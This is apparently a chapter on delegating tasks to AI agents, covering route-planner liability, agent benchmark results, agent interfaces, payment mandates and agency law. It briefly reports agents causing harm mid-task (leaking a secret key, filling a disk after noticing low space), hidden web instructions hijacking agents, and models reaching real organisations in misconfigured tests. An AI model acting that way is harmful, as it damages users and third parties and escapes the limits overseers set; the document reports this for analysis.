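The amount the family receives may depend on how the state divides the loss. Suppose the loss is $5 million and the jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the supplier, 30 per cent to the county and 20 per cent to the developer. If each pays only its own share and a statute limits the county's liability to $1 million, the family receives $2.5 million from the supplier and $1 million each from the county and the developer, a total of $4.5 million. If the supplier is bankrupt, the family receives only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the missing money from the developer. The county may pay nothing if the decision not to put up a barrier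 counts as discretionary.

In the EU, the family would start with the developer. The family would show that the route crossed a bridge that had been gone for two months, which should be enough to make the claim plausible and obtain the logs. Driving into a river is a typical result of being routed over a missing bridge, so the court would probably presume causation once the family had proved the defect. The developer couldn't avoid liability by pointing to the date when the driver installed the app, or reduce its payment because the county had left the road open. The family could collect the full loss from the developer, or from the supplier if the court treated its data as a defective component. The developer could then try to recover money from the supplier, and from the county as far as national law allows.

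The developer's best remaining argument is that the missing bridge was mere information. If that argument succeeded, the family would have to prove negligence under national law, without the presumptions that the AI Liability Directive might have provided.

Now suppose the bridge had passed a proper inspection and fallen only an hour before the crash. In the United States, a negligence claim would fail against everyone, since nobody had time to learn of the collapse. A strict liability claim would depend on whether the court thought a chart could be defective for omitting something so recent. Under the European directive, the planner would probably not be defective, because no driver is entitled to expect such a fast correction. The family would have to rely on insurance in either place. If the passenger had instead been in a self-driving car in Britain after the new system took effect, the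 insurer would pay if the car had caused the accident by failing to stop, even though nobody could have corrected the map in time.

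## Delegating to AI agents where the environment is only partly structured

A driver going to a concert can let navigation software choose her route. She can also ask an AI agent to buy the tickets and book a hotel near the hall. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf. Like a route planner, it does reasoning that a person has delegated, but its task is much harder.

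A user gives a route planner an exact address, but she might ask an AI agent for good seats that aren't too expensive. The agent then has to decide part of the goal as well as the means. In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, vague goals also made people more willing to let a machine cheat for them.

The planner can choose only among the links in its graph, but the agent has no fixed set of options. If the concert has sold out, it might try a resale site, pick another night or email the box office, and nobody can compare all the possibilities. The agent's environment also suits it less well than the planner's does. Most online shops have a basket and a checkout, but designers lay out the pages for people, who know that a countdown clock is usually a sales trick, while an agent may take it for a real deadline.

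### How often agents finish a long task

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide to the claims system, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting anything.

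Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the agent passes, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes them all. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the June tests, with a partial score of 54.8 per cent and a strict score of 20.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 and 13.0 per cent.

The partial score is a reasonable guide for someone who plans to finish the work herself, but the strict score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task and leave, since a claim for the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in this test, or roughly $350 per fully completed task. It fully completed about a fifth of the tasks, and the user would still have to find out which ones.

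Small error rates add up over a long task. If each action had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of ruining the result, an agent would complete 86 per cent of tasks with 30 actions but only 22 per cent of tasks with 300. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5 per cent on a version of the older OSWorld benchmark, where tasks take about 30 steps, while leading agents average more than 300 steps per task on the new one. The calculation ignores agents' ability to repair mistakes, although they spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on doing so. Length also isn't the only problem, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20 to 24 per cent of even the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed any task that takes a person over 163 minutes.

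The agents could usually operate the software. They failed because they lost track of the user's conditions, missed new information, guessed when they could have asked, or didn't check the result. In other words, they often overlooked defeaters. Some also caused harm on the way to the goal. One agent published a project with a secret access key still in it, and another filled a disk with audio files although it had noticed how little space was left.

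Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Later scores are also harder to compare, because researchers don't always use the whole benchmark. *RSIAgent* (2026), for instance, reports results on an 82-task subset.

### Ordinary pages and interfaces for software

If web pages are hard for agents, website owners could give them a simpler interface. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared how agents performed with ordinary web pages and with three alternatives, using four simulated online shops and 91 shopping tasks. The alternatives were a search engine over text already collected from the pages, a set of functions defined separately for each shop, and a question-and-answer service with a standard format. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent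 misses correct products or includes wrong ones.

| Task | Ordinary pages | The three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exactly specified product | 0.77 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Find a vaguely described product | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Fill a basket or check out | 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The average score over all tasks was 0.67 with ordinary pages and 0.75 to 0.77 with the alternatives, which were also about five times as fast. The gain was large for exact requests but not clear for vague ones. This makes sense, because a better interface helps an agent carry out a request but doesn't help it work out what the user meant. Results also varied by model. On ordinary pages, GPT-4.1 completed every basket and checkout task, while GPT-5 completed only two thirds of them.

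A structured interface can also hinder an agent if it omits actions the agent needs. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 440 identical desktop tasks. Some agents used the screen, as a person would, and others used a set of commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2 per cent, although the command agent used a newer model. The commands could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the conditions that the tests checked. When the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3 per cent, but this is an upper bound because they used the tests to work out what was missing. An incomplete set of commands has the same fault as Millgram's vaccination form, which did not include the right answer among its options.

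It may be best to give agents both the screen and a structured interface. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.65 per cent of tasks with the screen alone, 53.23 per cent with a structured interface alone, and 75.12 per cent with both.

The difference in accuracy between agents using a screen and agents using a separate interface may be shrinking as agents improve. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the two on four kinds of task, including navigating simulated buildings, and found scores within four points of each other. The paper used screens built specially for these tasks, so an ordinary website might be harder. But it also cites other tests in which the strongest agents did as well or better through the screen. If this continues, accuracy will become a weaker reason to build separate interfaces for agents than identifying agents, limiting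 them and recording what they do.

### Roads and licence plates for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building systems around agents to attribute actions to someone, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm. They compare training an agent with training a driver, and these systems with traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

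For attribution, Chan and colleagues suggest linking an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay private, with a trusted intermediary revealing it only when someone has a claim. An agent could also carry certificates, for example about which tools it can use. However, a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. They mention TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and research suggesting that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others.

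A website could give AI agents a separate channel, which it could close in an emergency without shutting out people. The channel could also reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that hidden instructions on a page hijack an agent. An oversight layer would monitor the agent and let a person step in, for example to reject a payment. It would have the weaknesses of any human monitoring, so it would work best if it interrupted people rarely and for good reasons.

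Chan and colleagues suggest incident reports and rollbacks for dealing with harm. A rollback voids or undoes an action, such as a mistaken change to a company's payroll. This works for records that the company controls, but not for an email that a stranger has already read. A company can benefit from rollbacks even if no other company adopts them, unlike agent identity numbers, which are useful only if others recognise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature.

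Chan and colleagues warned that separate channels would be easier to introduce while agents still struggled with ordinary pages. The newer results suggest that this period may be ending.

### How a payment protocol works

Payments are further along than most of this infrastructure. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a set of rules for proving that a purchase by an agent matches what a person authorised. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the agent may buy and pay. Suppose our driver wants two concert tickets for at most $300 and will be at work when they go on sale. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

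1. The agent turns her request into two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay.
2. She reads the limits on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, and signs. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The agent finds tickets for $280, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout that lists the items and the price.
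4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the checkout.
5. The company that holds her payment details, such as a wallet provider, checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a credential for the payment.
6. The merchant receives this credential and the checkout mandates. It checks the hash and the limits that apply to the purchase, and its payment processor takes the money.
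7. The merchant issues a signed receipt for the checkout, and the processor issues one for the payment.

If she is present, she can skip the open mandates and sign the final checkout herself. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking. The height barriers at Bishton Road work in much the same way.

The mandates and receipts remain as evidence, but they settle some disputes better than others.

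| Dispute | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant changed the order after the agent signed | The hash no longer matches | Very little |
| The agent spent $450 | Her limit was $300 | Who pays if nobody checked the limit |
| The agent bought seats behind a pillar | The purchase was within her limits | Whether it misunderstood her, and who bears the loss |
| The tickets never arrived | What the merchant agreed to sell | Whether it delivered them |
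| A thief used her unlocked phone | Which credential signed the mandate | Who was holding the phone |

The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long the parties must keep the records, or how to retrieve them. Contracts, card rules and consumer law therefore still determine who loses the money.

The third dispute is the hardest, because the agent writes the mandate that the user signs. If she asked for Saturday and the agent wrote "this weekend", the signed record will support the agent, and she could have prevented the error only by noticing it on the screen. The experiments on monitoring suggest that she might well miss it. A mandate can also contain only limits that software can check. Eco, a payments company, lists budgets, allowed payees, dates and rules for repeated purchases. Someone could add a limit for seats with a clear view only if merchants recorded which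 seats have one. So the user states her goal in ordinary words, but the part that the protocol enforces is again a form.

It is unclear how many people buy things this way. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, but their support doesn't show that anyone is using the protocol. In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) says that a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added purchases without a person present, is still a pre-release.

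There are also competing protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make different protocols work together. Until they succeed, a merchant may have to support several systems, and a shop may accept none of the mandates an agent can produce.

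### When one agent hires another

The payment protocol does not yet cover an agent that passes its authority to a second agent, as the concert-goer's agent might if it left the hotel booking to a specialist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for such chains. It treats delegation as a series of decisions about who does each task, what authority passes on, who is responsible and accountable, where each role ends, what the delegator intends, and why the parties should trust each other. The framework applies to people and AI systems, and is meant to let them adapt when circumstances change or something fails unexpectedly.

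Two other papers propose ways to limit a chain of delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would narrow what an agent can reach as authority passes from one agent to the next. For example, if the user allows $900 for the whole trip, her agent might give the hotel agent $400 to spend by Friday. The hotel agent could then pass on no more than $400. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation lets the agent act for a limited time, unless that person revokes it sooner.

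Narrowing an agent's scope limits the damage from a misunderstanding but doesn't prevent one. The hotel agent never saw the original request, so if it wasn't told that the room should be near the hall, it may book a cheap one an hour away. If the agent is tied to its owner, the hotel knows whom to contact, but the owner may have done nothing wrong if a software defect caused the mistake.

### Principals, agents and a chatbot's promise

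In agency law, a principal authorises an agent to act for them. A contract the agent makes binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, or if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had it (apparent authority). A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards.

American law doesn't regard software as a legal agent. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The open question is how far courts should apply the rest of agency law to software.

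The rules on authority apply fairly well to AI agents. Suppose the driver set a limit of $300 and the agent paid $450. If she had given the agent her card and shop account without telling the merchant about the limit, the merchant could reasonably believe that the agent was free to spend $450, so she might have to pay. If the merchant had received a signed mandate with the $300 limit, it could not reasonably believe this. The mandate shows what the merchant was told about the agent's authority, which is the most important fact under these rules.

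Agency law's rules on compensation and loyalty are harder to apply to software. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate his principal, but software has no money, so the driver bears the extra $150 unless the law treats the developer as the agent. Human agents also owe loyalty, so they may not secretly take commission from a seller. The law would have to apply that duty to the company that runs the software. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt accepts that agency law helps to identify the problems, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act so quickly and whose decisions are so hard to interpret.

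Responsibility is easier to assign when a firm's own software misleads a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page on the site, which explained that the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

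In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline made an argument that implied its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal that decides small claims called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not need to decide whether software can be an agent, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because the airline chose the chatbot and could correct it. The reasoning is less helpful to someone whose own agent makes a mistake when dealing with a shop, since the shop may not have told the agent anything false.

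### What carries over from the road

For AI agents, as on the road, the best protection is often a limit that doesn't depend on the reasoner. If a bank refuses payments over $300, an agent can't make a larger one, however badly it has misread the request. But somebody has to confirm that the limit exists. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests, because the boundary the tests were supposed to have was absent.

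Like the route planner, an agent that looks for the best offer tends to pick out errors. If ten shops sell a camera for $500 and another mistakenly lists a $50 camera case as the camera, an agent looking for the lowest price may choose the case. A dishonest seller can exploit this. In the test by Steiner and colleagues, agents did worse at finding the cheapest suitable product than an exactly specified one. This tendency can't be the whole reason, because the agents also missed correct offers. A user can reduce the risk by telling the agent to ask her about any price far below the others.

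Past success is a weaker guide for agents than for routes because an agent's tasks differ more from one another. Completing 3,000 grocery orders is very weak evidence that an agent can file a visa application. The five questions about counting, defeaters, maintenance, exceptions and undetected errors therefore need separate answers for each kind of task, and new answers when the developer changes the model.

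Corrections are less reliable as well. Once a map company removes a missing bridge from its map, no planner using the updated map will send anyone there. A developer can train an agent not to confuse a camera with its case, but can't be sure that the agent will recognise the same mistake with a printer and its ink. Errors may also take longer to find. A driver at a broken bridge can see the gap if there is enough light, whereas a hotel booking for the wrong month looks like any other booking until the guest arrives.

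A seller may profit when an agent buys the wrong thing, whereas other road users usually want to avoid a collision as much as the driver does. Structuring an environment for agents therefore means protecting them from some of the people they deal with, as well as making their surroundings easier to interpret.

For the concert, the driver can let the agent search and fill the basket, since a mistake at that stage costs nothing. If the tickets are refundable, she can reasonably let it buy them within a spending limit. If they aren't, she should approve the final checkout and check the date and seats before the price.
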